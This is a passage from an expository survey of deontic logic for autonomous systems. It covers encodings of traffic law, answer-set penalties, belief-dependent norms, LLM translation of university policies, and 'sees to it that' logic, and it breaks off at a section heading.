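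For an organisation that has collected information without an order, the prover derives both O¬collect and O destroy. The first is the duty it violated, and the second is the remedy. Temporal logic could not provide both. Horty's extensions lost the duty that the late robot had failed to meet, whereas "promise ⇒<sub>O</sub> deliver ⊗ apologise" keeps it. The robot also doesn't acquire the odd duty to deliver on time *and* apologise for being late, because the logic doesn't combine two obligations into one.

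Some contrary-to-duty obligations are not remedies, since Jones doesn't make up for staying at home by not telling the neighbours he is coming. Each of the three norms in his story needs its own rule. Given the fact that he stays at home, the prover derives that he ought to go and that he ought not to tell the neighbours he is coming. The rule that he ought to tell them doesn't apply, because its premise is that he goes.

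A designer who wants deontic detachment can use "Jones ought to go" as the premise instead. Then the two rules about telling conflict, and without a ranking the prover derives neither conclusion. So the logic doesn't settle the old dispute between factual and deontic detachment, and whoever writes each rule chooses between them. With factual detachment, Smith still has a duty to kill his mother gently if the theory contains the fact that he kills her, but the prover doesn't go on to derive a duty to kill her.

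### Two encodings of traffic law

Bhuiyan and colleagues translated the Queensland overtaking rules by hand. They turned each phrase into an atomic statement, such as "driver can safely overtake vehicle", and identified the obligations, prohibitions and permissions. They then arranged the statements into if-then form and wrote the result in defeasible deontic logic. They recommend a common pattern for naming statements because, according to earlier research by Witt and colleagues, different people formalising the same law produce very different results.

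Rule 141, which forbids overtaking on the left, became one prohibition and seven permissions. The permissions cover cases such as cyclists, multi-lane roads and vehicles turning right. One permission is narrower than the law. The Queensland text permits a driver to pass a stationary vehicle on the left if this is safe, but the encoding reuses a condition from an earlier exception and requires that the driver can pass safely in a marked lane. On a road without lane markings, the program would forbid passing that the law allows. No prover could detect this mistake, because the formulas are consistent and only a comparison with the text reveals it.

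To test the encoding, Bhuiyan and colleagues built a compliance checker and applied it to 40 overtaking manoeuvres in eight traffic scenarios, each with two clear cases and three borderline ones. They asked ordinary drivers and experts whether each manoeuvre was legal and, if not, why.

In the clear cases, participants agreed with the program about legality 84% of the time and about the reasons 86% of the time. Agreement fell to about 59% in the borderline cases, which Bhuiyan and colleagues take as a sign that these cases really were borderline. That is plausible, but it also means that the borderline results are weak evidence of whether the encoding is right. The disagreement in the clear cases, about one time in six, is harder to explain this way. It could come from the formulas, from the distances that the program treated as safe or from drivers who misunderstood the law, and the experiment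 doesn't separate these causes.

Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022), in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, encoded the UK Highway Code with much simpler logic. They went through all 307 rules, left out those that don't concern autonomous cars, and produced 313 rules in the programming language Prolog. The Prolog rules outnumber the originals because one original rule often contains several instructions. The rule on driving in poor visibility, for example, became one Prolog rule for turning headlights and fog lights on and another for turning fog lights off.

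The program advises the car, which still makes the decision. The car reports whether the situation is normal or an emergency, what it believes about the road and what it intends to do. The program finds every rule whose conditions match the report and returns the actions those rules call for. It labels an action "must" if the Highway Code makes it a legal requirement and "should" if the Code only recommends it. One query about a car approaching a red light took about a millisecond.

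Collenette and colleagues tested the adviser in a simulated grid world with two kinds of driver. One followed all the advice, and the other, which they call "morally bankrupt", followed only the advice labelled "must". Both stopped at traffic lights and overtook a slow car safely, but the second then stayed in the overtaking lane. When turning right across oncoming traffic, the first driver waited for a gap, while the second turned in front of the other cars.

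Collenette and colleagues say that the second driver, strictly speaking, keeps to the law. But their example of the adviser's output also labels showing consideration for others and driving with care as "must" actions, and turning in front of oncoming traffic is hard to reconcile with either. The driver apparently had no way to translate "show consideration" into a movement of the car, so it obeyed only the legal duties specific enough to act on.

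In the Highway Code's implicit hierarchy, a police officer's signals override temporary signs, which override permanent signs, which override everyday rules. Collenette and colleagues did not model this hierarchy in the adviser or check whether its recommended actions conflict. If an officer waves a car through a red light, the adviser could recommend both stopping and going. A superiority relation between rules would handle this case directly.

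### Norms as penalties

Answer set programming is another way to handle exceptions. A programmer describes what a solution must look like, and a solver finds the sets of statements, called answer sets, that fit the description. A weak constraint penalises an answer set that has some undesirable feature. Each penalty has a weight and a level, and the solver minimises the total weight at the highest level first, then at the next level down.

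In Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, norms work through such penalties. If a norm calls for an obligation, any answer set without that obligation pays for it. A small penalty at the lowest level also applies to every obligation, so that the solver doesn't invent duties that no norm calls for. Hatschka and colleagues tested the method on three standard puzzles:

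- *Ross's paradox.* The norm is that the agent ought to mail a letter. The solver finds no obligation to burn it, and "mail or burn" never appears as a single duty.
- *Plato's dilemma.* A child's emergency again conflicts with a promise to meet a friend. The penalty for neglecting the child has the higher level, and a separate constraint rules out doing both. The only optimal answer set contains the duty to help the child.
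- *The fence.* A cottage must have no fence. If it has one, the fence must be white. If the cottage is by the sea, it may have a fence.

The fence puzzle combines a contrary-to-duty obligation (if there is a fence, it must be white) with an exception (a cottage by the sea may have a fence). It shows why a contrary-to-duty obligation can't be treated as an exception. Reading the colour rule as "There may be a fence if it is white" would make a white fence fully acceptable, when it is only the better of two violations. A cottage by the sea may have a fence of any colour. Hatschka and colleagues obtain this result, but they have to write the seaside exception into both the colour rule and the prohibition on fences.

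A remedy chain would handle the seaside cottage without the extra condition. The chain is the rule "no fence ⊗ white fence", and a stronger rule permits fences by the sea. At the seaside, the stronger rule overrides the prohibition, so a fence does not violate it and the prover never derives the duty to make the fence white. Inland, a fence violates the prohibition, so that duty applies.

The penalties have an advantage when several weak reasons together outweigh a stronger one, a case that caused trouble for Horty's theory. If helping with the heavy bag has weight 3 and each of the three reasons for delivering has weight 2, all at the same level, then neglecting the delivery incurs a penalty of 6 and neglecting the bag incurs a penalty of 3. The robot should therefore deliver, and the designer doesn't have to write a special rule for the combination. But as Hatschka and colleagues point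 out, weights and levels make all obligations comparable, including any that the designer would rather leave unranked.

Hatschka and colleagues exclude every answer set in which an action is obligatory and the agent doesn't take it. In their encoding, "the agent ought to do this" therefore implies "the agent does this", the same principle that made "always" unsuitable as a translation of "ought". In Plato's dilemma, the broken promise appears only as a penalty, not as an unfulfilled obligation, so anyone who wants to know what the agent did wrong has to check which penalties apply.

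Hatschka and colleagues compared their method with defeasible deontic logic in a version of the video game Pac-Man. In both systems, a normative supervisor, which is a module that filters out an agent's forbidden actions, kept a trained player from eating ghosts. Each system played 1,000 games under each set of rules:

| Rules and reasoner | Games won | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game | Average time |
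|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ghosts allowed, defeasible deontic logic | 90.7% | 0.023 | 0.020 | 10.1 s |
| No ghosts allowed, answer sets | 91.2% | 0.013 | 0.018 | 6.7 s |
| Orange ghosts allowed, defeasible deontic logic | 94.0% | 0.010 | 0.790 | 9.8 s |
| Orange ghosts allowed, answer sets | 90.6% | 0.001 | 0.788 | 6.5 s |

The answer set version ate fewer forbidden ghosts under both sets of rules. It also ran faster, even though reasoning in defeasible deontic logic takes only linear time, so the efficiency of the software evidently mattered more than theoretical complexity. When the player could eat orange ghosts, the answer set version won fewer games. Hatschka and colleagues suggest that it would lose rather than eat a blue ghost. However, the comparison is between two complete systems, so the better results could come from how someone encoded "don't eat the ghost" as much as from the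 logic.

For that encoding, Hatschka and colleagues had to list the relative positions from which a move could lead to eating a ghost, because ghosts move unpredictably. They expect more trouble with duties such as "see to it that the child stays dry", because an agent can fail in this duty without doing anything to make the child wet. It may have to keep the child indoors when rain is coming.

### When a duty depends on what the agent believes

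In the overtaking example, ignorance made the car cautious because safety was a condition of the exception. If a duty itself depends on a fact, ignorance can have the opposite effect. Suppose a car must not move right if a cyclist is on that side. If the car can't see whether one is there, it can't prove that the prohibition applies.

Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, let the condition of a norm mention an agent's beliefs. ("Doxastic" means concerning belief.) Their language distinguishes two prohibitions that are easy to confuse:

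- If the car believes that a cyclist is there, it must not move right.
- If the car can't rule out that a cyclist is there, it must not move right.

A car that is unsure has a duty to stay put only under the second. The logic allows an action to be both obligatory and forbidden without contradiction. The agent then chooses the decision whose violations have the smallest total weight. If it is unsure of the facts, it assumes the worst case for each decision.

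In the main example, an emergency vehicle is approaching from behind. The car ought to move right to let it pass, and violating this norm costs 1. Moving right into a cyclist's path costs 2. The car doesn't know whether a cyclist is there:

| Decision | Cost with no cyclist | Cost with a cyclist | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Stay | 1 | 1 | 1 |

From the car's point of view, staying is best. If there is in fact no cyclist, moving right would have been better.

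Engesser and Ciabattoni remove the disagreement by rewriting the norms. The car must move right if it believes an emergency vehicle is coming and has ruled out a cyclist, and it must not move right if it can't rule one out. Staying now violates nothing, whether or not there is a cyclist. They prove that the agent's own view and the objective view always agree under four conditions: the norms depend only on the agent's beliefs, those beliefs are accurate, the agent knows which norms are in force, and every available decision is consistent with the facts. A program can then convert the search for the best decision into weighted partial MaxSAT, a standard optimisation problem for which solvers already exist. The general problem is still harder than proof in defeasible deontic logic. Even without beliefs, testing whether a formula of their logic can be true is NP-complete, so no known method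 is fast in every case.

The rewriting creates a problem that the example doesn't show. If the duty to yield depends on the car believing that an emergency vehicle is coming, a car whose microphones have failed never acquires the duty. The worse a car's sensors are, the fewer duties of this kind it has. The language can't express an obligation to have a belief, so a designer can't solve this by requiring the car to know what is behind it. The designer could instead require the car to perform some action, such as checking a sensor.

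### Actions that create duties

Every norm so far was in place before the agent acted, and the agent's situation determined which norms applied. But agents also take on new duties by acting, for instance when they sign a contract. Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap (2026), in *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus*, model this with a language in which each situation is a history of actions. They use a small example about a door:

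| The agent's action | Duty that begins | Duty that ends |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the door | None | None |
| Unlocks the door | Lock the door | None |
| Locks the door | Notify the manager | Lock the door |
| Notifies the manager | None | Notify the manager |

The difficulty, known as the frame problem, is specifying what each action leaves unchanged without writing a separate axiom for every duty it doesn't affect. For example, going to another door shouldn't cancel the duty to lock this one. The usual solution in the situation calculus, due to Raymond Reiter, gives each property a single axiom that lists everything that can make it true or false. Otherwise, the property doesn't change. Kalala and colleagues write an axiom of this kind for obligations.

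Kalala and colleagues keep the ideal alternatives of standard deontic logic and let each action change which alternatives count as ideal. They state a theorem with three parts: certain actions create an obligation, fulfilling the obligation ends it, and otherwise it persists. They omit the proof of the first part for lack of space.

The second part is flawed. To show that a duty has ended, the proof derives that what the duty required is false in *every* ideal alternative. By the definition of obligation, the opposite is then obligatory, so once the agent has notified the manager, it ought to be the case that the manager has not been notified. To end a duty without creating the opposite one, the axiom would need to allow some ideal alternatives where the required outcome holds and others where it doesn't. The example also sets no deadline for locking the door, so an agent that keeps putting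 it off never clearly violates the duty.

### Letting a language model do the translation

All these encodings need someone who knows both the rules and the logic, so translating a large collection of rules takes a lot of expert work. *PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya, 2026) used a large language model for much of this work on 81 pages of policies from the Asian Institute of Technology, covering matters such as fees, housing and grievances.

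The system divides the documents into sentences. The language model labels each sentence as an obligation, a permission, a prohibition or none of these, and writes the rules it finds as logical formulas. For example, "students must register before classes begin" becomes "for every x, if x is a student, it is obligatory that x registers before classes begin". Fixed translation rules turn the formulas into checks on a database. An obligation requires a certain entry to be present, a prohibition requires it to be absent, and a permission produces only an informational note.

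The 1,663 sentences yielded 443 rules. The system identified the type of norm correctly 86.9% of the time, compared with the 69.5% that a program would reach by labelling every rule an obligation. On a sample of 69 database checks, the system scored 0.866 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that reflects both wrong and missing results. It failed to produce a usable formula for 92 rules, about a fifth of the total, mostly because of long lists of conditions and embedded bullet points. For these rules, it translated the text directly into a database check.

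On 200 clauses from lease contracts, the average F1 across types of norm fell from 0.810 to 0.370, and F1 for permissions was only 0.038. Leases often grant permission with the words "shall be entitled to", and the system associated "shall" with obligation. Kaewsawee and colleagues also found errors in the human labels for the university's policies. Twelve sentences had been wrongly labelled as permissions, including two that used "may not" to forbid something.

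A separate problem was that a language model tends to invent a name for each property, and a check that refers to a non-existent name doesn't test any real data. Kaewsawee and colleagues dealt with this by making the model choose from a list of permitted names. In a test on 15 rules from the GDPR, this raised the number of exact matches from 1 to 11, but the other four rules still had the wrong name.

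The system is weakest at handling rules that override other rules, which defeasible deontic logic handles best. For example, the registrar may waive a course requirement for a student in hardship. The system found and recorded twelve such relations, but it doesn't reason with them. Without a further layer of reasoning, a program that runs the checks could report a student with a valid waiver as breaking the rules. Kaewsawee and colleagues leave that layer to future work.

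Repeated runs of the system gave identical database checks. This is useful for auditing, but a translation can be wrong in the same way every time. The mistaken "marked lane" condition in the Queensland encoding suggests that a reviewer has to compare each formula with its source text, whether a person or a program wrote the formula.

### Who decides what counts as a safe distance

The overtaking derivation took "safe" as a given fact, but on the road a system has to determine whether it is true. Legislators deliberately use vague terms in traffic laws because they cannot list every combination of speed, weather and road surface. United Nations Regulation 157 nevertheless requires automated lane-keeping systems to comply with the traffic rules of the country where they operate.

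Westhofen and colleagues (also in the volume edited by Borges and colleagues) worked with a car manufacturer, a software company and a law firm to formalise the German rules for motorway driving. The lawyers defined each term using simpler terms until the team reached something it assumed a car could observe. They formalised 111 rules with more than 600 terms. Fewer than 60 terms could not be fully defined, but these recur in many rules, so only 62% of the formalised rules were complete.

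One German rule requires drivers to keep a distance that is "generally" large enough to stop if the vehicle in front suddenly brakes. The word "generally" allows for exceptions, such as driving in a convoy or moving off after waiting in traffic, and nobody can list them all. Westhofen and colleagues therefore wrote two versions of the rule. The first identifies cases where the driver definitely complies, and it applies to every car outside a convoy. The second identifies cases where the driver definitely violates the rule, and it applies only to cars outside a convoy travelling faster than 10 metres per second.

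If a car outside a convoy follows another vehicle too closely at 8 metres per second, it fails the test for certain compliance but is too slow to count as a certain violation. The formulas leave this case undecided, which is more honest than choosing a threshold and presenting the answer as law. The car must still choose a following distance, however. It can aim for certain compliance, though it will then sometimes leave more room than the law requires.

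Even terms that look precise can cause mistakes. Westhofen and colleagues describe a machine-learning engineer who trains a car to recognise vehicles using only pictures of ordinary wheeled vehicles. If the lawyer's definition of "vehicle" includes rail vehicles, the car may drive too close to a tram even though everyone agreed on the formula.

Engineers can also choose numbers themselves, as in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that defines safe distance by a formula. But a manufacturer's formula doesn't determine what the law means. Bhuiyan and colleagues note that in Australia only the courts can give an authoritative interpretation, so they had no official answer to check their encoding against. This is a good reason to put thresholds in constitutive rules, separate from the duties that use them. If a court decides that one metre is too close when passing a cyclist,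 the designer can change the definition of "safe" and leave the overtaking rule as it is.

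## How "sees to it that" represents an agent's choice

In the encodings of traffic law, "overtake" is only a label. A prover can derive that a driver must not overtake, but the theory does not represent the driver, the driver's alternatives, or the other road users whose behaviour affects the result. This encoding is enough when the law names a particular manoeuvre, but not for a duty to avoid collisions, because whether two cars collide usually depends on what both cars do.

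"See to it that" (stit) logic starts from agents' options. *Where Responsibility Takes You* (Canavotto, 2020) traces it to a tradition that goes back to St Anselm and that Brian Chellas and others revived in the 1960s. Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff began developing stit itself in 1988, and Horty extended it to groups and strategies in 2001.

### Moments, histories and choices

A stit model begins with a tree of moments. The tree can branch towards the future but not towards the past, so if two different moments both come before a third, one of them comes before the other. A history is a path through the tree to which no further moment can be added, so it represents one complete course of events. Many histories can pass through the same moment, each representing a way events could continue from there.

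When two cars approach a junction, we can't evaluate "there will be a crash" until we specify which future we mean. Stit logic therefore evaluates formulas at a pair m/h, where m is a moment and h is a history that passes through it. The formula □p now means "it is settled that p" and is true at m/h if p is true at m on every history through m. ◇p means "it is still possible that p" and is true at m/h if p is true at m on at least one history through m.

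At each moment, each agent has a set of choices. A choice is the set of histories that remain open once the agent has made it. An agent's choices never overlap, and together they cover every history through the moment. In one of Canavotto's examples, 52 cards lie face up on a table and Alice picks the ace of spades. Her choice excludes every history on which she picks a different card at that moment. Many histories remain open, since her pick doesn't determine whether her neighbour will ring the doorbell.

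One of the two conditions that stit models impose on choices is that agents can't choose now between histories that separate only later. If a car can turn left or right after braking, its choice to brake now leaves both turns open. *Cut-free Calculi and Relational Semantics for Temporal STIT Logics* (2019) calls this condition "no choice between undivided histories".

The other condition is the independence of agents, which means that any choice one agent can make is compatible with any choice the other agents can make at the same moment. *In the realm of agents* (Belnap and Perloff, 1993) illustrates this with a picture borrowed from John von Neumann, in which one agent picks a row of a grid, the other picks a column, and every square has an outcome.

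### Two cars at a junction

Cars A and B are approaching a junction. At moment m, A either brakes or keeps going, while B either yields or keeps going. They crash only if both keep going. With one history for each combination, the model looks like this:

| | B yields | B keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| **A brakes** | h1: no crash | h2: no crash |
| **A keeps going** | h3: no crash | h4: crash |

A's choices are the rows, {h1, h2} and {h3, h4}, and B's are the columns, {h1, h3} and {h2, h4}. "Crash" is short for "there will be a crash", so that we can evaluate it at m.

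There are two standard ways to define "A sees to it that p":

- [A cstit: p] is true at m/h if p is true at m on every history in the choice that A makes on h.
- [A dstit: p] is true at m/h if [A cstit: p] is true there and p is false at m on at least one history through m.

The "c" in cstit stands for Chellas, who proposed a similar operator. *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* (Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard, 2007) notes that his version did not require agents to be independent. The "d" in dstit stands for "deliberative", after Aristotle's remark that we deliberate only about future events that could turn out otherwise. Franz von Kutschera and Horty each proposed dstit in the 1980s, and Horty and Belnap later studied it at length in *The deliberative stit*.

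Suppose A brakes. Its choice is {h1, h2}, and there is no crash on either history, whatever B does, so [A cstit: ¬crash] is true. A crash was possible, because there is one on h4, so [A dstit: ¬crash] is also true.

Suppose both cars keep going, which puts them on h4. A's choice is {h3, h4}. There is a crash on h4 but not on h3, so A does not see to it that there is a crash. B's choice is {h2, h4}, and there is no crash on h2, so B does not see to it either.

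Together, A and B do see to it that there is a crash on h4. A group's choice is the overlap of its members' choices, and {h3, h4} and {h2, h4} overlap only in h4. There is a crash on every history in the pair's choice, so [{A, B} cstit: crash] is true on h4. The corresponding dstit formula is also true, since the other three histories have no crash.

If A keeps going and B yields, there is no crash, but only B sees to it that there is none. A record of outcomes would not distinguish this case from the one in which A brakes. The stit operators do, because they separate a car that prevented a crash from one that avoided it by luck.

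Together, the operators ◇ and cstit also distinguish what could happen from what an agent can bring about. The formula ◇[A cstit: p] means that at least one of A's choices guarantees p. In the example, ◇crash is true but ◇[A cstit: crash] is false, because A needs B's help to crash. Similarly, the gambler with $5 has a choice that contains both a history on which it wins and a history on which it loses. It could end up with $10, but none of its choices guarantees that.

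In "an agent sees to it that p", p can be a statement about how events unfold over time. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas allow formulas of the branching-time logic CTL* inside the operators, so their logic can express, for example, that a car sees to it that it eventually returns to its lane.

### How the two operators behave

Cstit obeys the usual laws of necessity, because it amounts to "necessarily, given what A is doing". For any agent A, the following are always true:

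- [A cstit: p] → p
- □p → [A cstit: p]
- [A cstit: p] → [A cstit: [A cstit: p]]
- ¬[A cstit: p] → [A cstit: ¬[A cstit: p]]

The second law oddly implies that if it is already settled that it will rain, then A sees to it that it will rain, whether or not A brakes. Dstit avoids this by requiring that the outcome could have failed to occur. The outcome must therefore fail on some history outside A's present choice, which means A also had another choice that did not guarantee it. A car whose brakes and steering have both failed may have only one choice, and then it does not see to anything in the dstit sense.

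Because of the extra requirement in dstit, an agent can deliberately see to a combined result without deliberately seeing to each part of it. Suppose the road is already wet. By braking, A deliberately sees to it that the road is wet and there is no crash, since this combination is false on h4. But A does not deliberately see to it that the road is wet, since the road is wet whatever A does. The reverse inference is still valid, so an agent that deliberately sees to each of two results also deliberately sees to both together.

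Each operator can express the other with the help of □:

- [A dstit: p] ↔ [A cstit: p] ∧ ¬□p
- [A cstit: p] ↔ [A dstit: p] ∨ □p

According to Canavotto, logicians typically build their systems on cstit because it is technically easier, and then define dstit in terms of it. Dstit seems closer to what people mean when they describe what a machine did, as in an incident report about a car, because it excludes facts that hold whatever the machine does, such as the weather.

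### What independence rules out

Independence has its own axiom:

◇[A cstit: p] ∧ ◇[B cstit: q] → ◇([A cstit: p] ∧ [B cstit: q])

If A can see to one thing and B can see to another, they can do so at the same moment. This means that A can never see to it that B sees to something unless that thing is settled anyway. Suppose that A picks a row of the grid on which B is certain to see to it that p. The row crosses every column, so every choice open to B must guarantee p. Then p is true in every square, whatever either car chooses. Balbiani and colleagues use this fact to define □p as "one agent sees to it that another sees to it that p" in any model with at least two agents.

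In everyday speech, people do make other people do things. Belnap and Perloff prove that "A sees to it that B sees to it" is also impossible for their original operator, and they accept that ordinary sentences of this form can be true. Their answer is that such sentences mean something else, which they illustrate with scenes from *The Three Musketeers*:

- The Queen tells d'Artagnan to retrieve her diamond tags. She sees to it that he has an *obligation* to retrieve them.
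- The Cardinal gives Monsieur Bonacieux a choice between spying on his wife and returning to his cell. He sees to it that Bonacieux will do one or the other.
- Kitty behaves provocatively towards d'Artagnan. She sees to it that he will *very probably* seduce her.

The same distinctions apply when a remote operator sends a stop signal to a self-driving car. If the car can still do otherwise, the operator has created a duty to stop. If the signal cuts the engine, the operator has seen to it that the car stops, but the car has not, because it had no choice.

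An agent can also prevent another from acting, but only by choosing first. For example, Count de Wardes kidnaps Madame Bonacieux, so she can't keep her rendezvous. Similarly, a lorry that parks across A's lane reduces the choices that A will have when it arrives. Independence rules out only one agent removing another's choices at the moment the other is making them.

Belnap and Perloff consider a possible counterexample in which Porthos can use the friends' few coins to repay a debt and Athos can use them to buy meals, but there aren't enough coins for both. Belnap and Perloff reply that if Porthos really can guarantee that the debt gets repaid, Athos can't guarantee the meals, because Athos's success depends on what Porthos does.

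The reply works, but it leaves the modeller more to do. If two robots want the only free charging point, "occupy the charger" can't be a choice for both. Each can choose to drive towards it, and the modeller then has to specify what happens when both do. Canavotto regards independence as a strong assumption and points out that stit has difficulties with cases where agents interfere with one another.

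### Refraining

When A keeps going, it does not see to it that there is no crash. It does not see to it that the rain stops either. Only the first of these failures is a case of refraining, because A could have prevented a crash but has no influence on the weather. Ruhr University Bochum's *Session 9*, a set of lecture notes based on Horty's work, compares two ways to capture the difference:

- A does not see to it that p, but it could: ¬[A dstit: p] ∧ ◇[A dstit: p].
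- A sees to it that it does not see to it that p: [A dstit: ¬[A dstit: p]].

The definition that describes a missed opportunity is equivalent to the one that describes an active choice. Whether A sees to something depends only on the choice A makes, so if A does not see to it that p, its choice guarantees that it does not. Dstit also requires that things could have been otherwise, which here means that A could have seen to it that p by choosing differently.

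Cstit can't replace dstit in the second definition. If it did, the last of the four laws above would imply that every agent that does not see to something refrains from it, so A would be refraining from stopping the rain.

In the two-car example, A refrains from preventing a crash whenever it keeps going, even if B yields and there is no crash. But if A brakes, it does not refrain from causing a crash in this sense, because it could not have guaranteed one. A car whose only option is to keep going does not refrain from anything. In general, an agent can see to it that p exactly when it can refrain from doing so.

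What if A refrains from refraining? Then it acts:

[A dstit: ¬[A dstit: ¬[A dstit: p]]] ↔ [A dstit: p]

The left-to-right direction follows from applying the first definition to the act of refraining. A is not refraining from seeing to it that p, but it could. Since it could refrain, it must also have a choice that sees to it that p, and since it is not refraining, it must be making that choice. From right to left, if A deliberately sees to it that p, then p could have failed. A therefore has another choice with which it would refrain, and it is not making that choice. For the two cars, this means that the only way for A not to keep going is to brake.

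With Belnap and Perloff's original operator, the equivalence requires the further assumption that an agent can't make an endless series of choices before a given moment without making a last one. Dstit doesn't need this assumption because it considers only the present choice.

Refraining matters for duties because it turns a prohibition into something an agent can do. When d'Artagnan's father tells him never to sell the old yellow horse, Belnap and Perloff read the order as telling him to see to it that he does not see to the sale. They conjecture that being forbidden to do something is always equivalent to being obliged to refrain from it.

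### Groups and bystanders

Larger groups have more control, since each new member's choice can only narrow the histories that remain open. So if a group sees to something, any larger group that contains it does too. Suppose a third car, C, is parked nearby and can switch its lights on or off. On h4, the group {A, B, C} sees to the crash, although C's choice had no effect on it.

Belnap and Perloff therefore define a stricter operator. A group *strictly* sees to it that p if it sees to it that p and no smaller group within it does. On h4, the pair {A, B} strictly sees to the crash, because neither car does so alone. The group {A, B, C} does not, because {A, B} sees to the crash without C.

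If A brakes and B yields, the pair sees to it that there is no crash, but not strictly, since either car's action would have been enough. Both cars still mattered, because each is essential to at least one group that prevents the crash, the group containing only itself. C is not essential to any such group. To find out who mattered, we therefore have to check all the groups that saw to the result, not only the largest.

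A group also sees to its own strict agency. Belnap and Perloff prove that when a group strictly sees to it that p, it sees to the combination of p and the negative condition in the definition, that no smaller group would have sufficed. This result is not obvious, because failing to do something is not generally an action.

### What the operator leaves out

A makes its choice at m, but the cars collide a second or two later, a delay that the shorthand "crash" leaves out. We can make it explicit by writing [A cstit: F collision], where F again means "now or later". Jan Broersen's version of stit, XSTIT, instead builds in a delay between an action and its effects.

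Belnap and Perloff's original operator is true at a moment if an earlier choice by the agent guaranteed that p would hold by then and if, before that choice, it was possible that p would not hold by then. This suits an investigator who wants to know, after an event, whose choice led to it. But actions take no time in any of these versions. A model could represent three seconds of braking as a series of choices, but not as one action that lasts three seconds.

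Probability is a bigger problem for machines. Suppose A's brakes fail once in a thousand attempts. The model now needs another history in which A tries to brake, B keeps going, and they crash. This history belongs to the choice {h1, h2}, so that choice no longer guarantees no crash, and in the model A can no longer prevent one. The result would be the same if the brakes failed half the time.

Belnap and Perloff advise against weakening "sees to it that" to "makes it likely that". They would keep the guarantee and put the probability into the result, so an agent could still see to it that a crash is *very unlikely*. They only sketch this proposal, partly because their original operator has a time gap that makes it confusing to combine with probabilities. The proposal seems well suited to a Markov decision process, which already contains the probabilities.

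The operators also represent contribution only as yes or no. On h4, neither A nor C individually sees to the crash, although A could have prevented it and C could not. The strict group operator identifies A and B but doesn't specify how much each contributed. The operators don't represent effort either. A car that brakes as hard as it can and a car that barely brakes see to the same result if both stop in time. Although stit theorists often use the word "choice", Canavotto stresses that it refers neither to an agent's intentions nor to how the agent decides.

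A stit formula records what an agent brings about but not how. If A could avoid the crash either by braking or by swerving onto the verge, [A dstit: ¬crash] is true whichever it does. The model represents these as two different choices, but each is a single event at a particular moment. Nothing identifies A's swerving today and its swerving tomorrow as the same kind of action, so the logic can't express a rule against swerving onto verges.

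*Action Types in Stit Semantics* (Horty and Pacuit, 2017) addresses this by adding action types, labels such as "brake" that can apply to many particular choices. Propositional dynamic logic, which computer scientists first developed to reason about programs, already has such labels. The formula [brake]¬crash means that there is no crash after any execution of "brake". But it is true whether or not the car brakes. Canavotto, following *Action Theories* (Herzig, Lorini and Troquard, 2018), describes this as potential rather than actual agency. To know what a car did, and not only what it could have done, we need to combine the labels with stit.

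Not everyone thinks labels for action types are necessary. One reason to add them is to express that an agent knows how to do something, which seems to require a type of action that the agent knows will work. *Doing without action types* (2020) shows that a standard stit logic with a knowledge operator can simulate analyses of knowing how that use action types. This removes one argument for action types, but traffic law forbids particular manoeuvres, and expressing a rule against overtaking on the left still requires some way to identify overtaking.

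## Deriving duties from the choices an agent has

The stit operators express what an agent brings about, but not what it ought to bring about. The simplest way to add duties is Meinong and Chisholm's reduction, which turns "A ought to see to it that p" into "it ought to be that A sees to it that p", written O[A cstit: p].

Horty makes the proposal precise by giving every history a utility, a number that measures how good that course of events is. The ideal histories at a moment are those with the highest utility, and O p is true if p is true on all of them.

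Unlike SDL, this version can distinguish what ought to be the case from what an agent ought to do. Ruhr University Bochum's *Session 10* (2019) uses the sentence "Albert ought to win the medal", which can mean that Albert deserves the medal or that he should do something to get it. If Albert can't guarantee a win, it still ought to be that he wins, but he has no obligation to see to it that he wins. He ought to see to it that he performs as well as he can.

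### The gambling problem

Now give the histories of the two cars at the junction these values:

| | B yields | B keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| **A brakes** | 6 | 6 |
| **A keeps going** | 10 | 0 (crash) |

On the best history, A keeps going and B yields, so it ought to be that A sees to it that A keeps going, although this risks the worst outcome. The agent with $5 is in the same position.

The best history contains no crash, so it ought to be that there is no crash. But A doesn't see to this on the best history, because its choice to keep going leaves a crash possible. More strangely, it therefore ought to be that A does *not* see to it that there is no crash. The notes from Ruhr University Bochum derive the same pair of statements for the gambler: it ought to win, and it ought not to see to it that it wins. This hardly matters for a gambler, since nobody can guarantee a win, but A could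 guarantee that there is no crash by braking.

### Dominance

Horty's solution is to compare choices instead of histories. For each choice, we look at what could happen under every combination of choices that the other agents might make:

- Choice K *weakly dominates* choice L if, whatever the other agents do, every history still open under K is at least as good as every history still open under L.
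- K *strongly dominates* L if K weakly dominates L and L doesn't weakly dominate K.
- A choice is *undominated*, or optimal, if no other choice strongly dominates it.

The dominance ought, ⊙[A cstit: p], is true if every one of A's undominated choices guarantees p.

Comparing actions case by case matters when the outcome also depends on someone else's choice. Suppose a student can study or slack, and an administrator picks either a tough examiner or an easy one. Slacking before an easy exam may turn out better than studying for a tough one, so not every outcome of studying is better than every outcome of slacking. But studying is better than slacking whichever examiner the administrator picks, so it strongly dominates slacking and the student ought to study.

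Car A does better to keep going if B yields (10 against 6) and to brake if B keeps going (6 against 0), so neither choice dominates the other. Together, these two undominated choices contain all four histories, so both guarantee only what is already settled. A therefore has no duty to gamble on B's behaviour, which is an improvement, but it also has no duty to brake or to avoid the crash. Similarly, the agent with $5 has no duty to gamble and no duty to refrain.

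Car B does have a duty, because yielding strongly dominates not yielding. If A brakes, B's choice makes no difference to the value, but if A keeps going, yielding is worth 10 and not yielding is worth 0. B therefore ought to yield, and thereby ought to see to it that there is no crash.

This result depends on the simplifying assumption, stated by Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, that all agents share a single value function, as if they were working towards a common goal. If each car instead had its own values and B also preferred to go first, B's choices would look just like A's, and neither car would have a duty to prevent the crash.

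When agents have separate values, they can also all end up worse off by doing their duty. *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems* (Shea-Blymyer, 2021) describes a game in which one player has two left shoes and the other has two right shoes. A matching pair is worth more than two odd shoes, and each player decides how many shoes to give away. Keeping both is the dominant choice, so each player ought to give nothing, and each ends up with a value of 2. If both violate this duty and give away one shoe, each gets a value of 3.

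### When the cases depend on the choice

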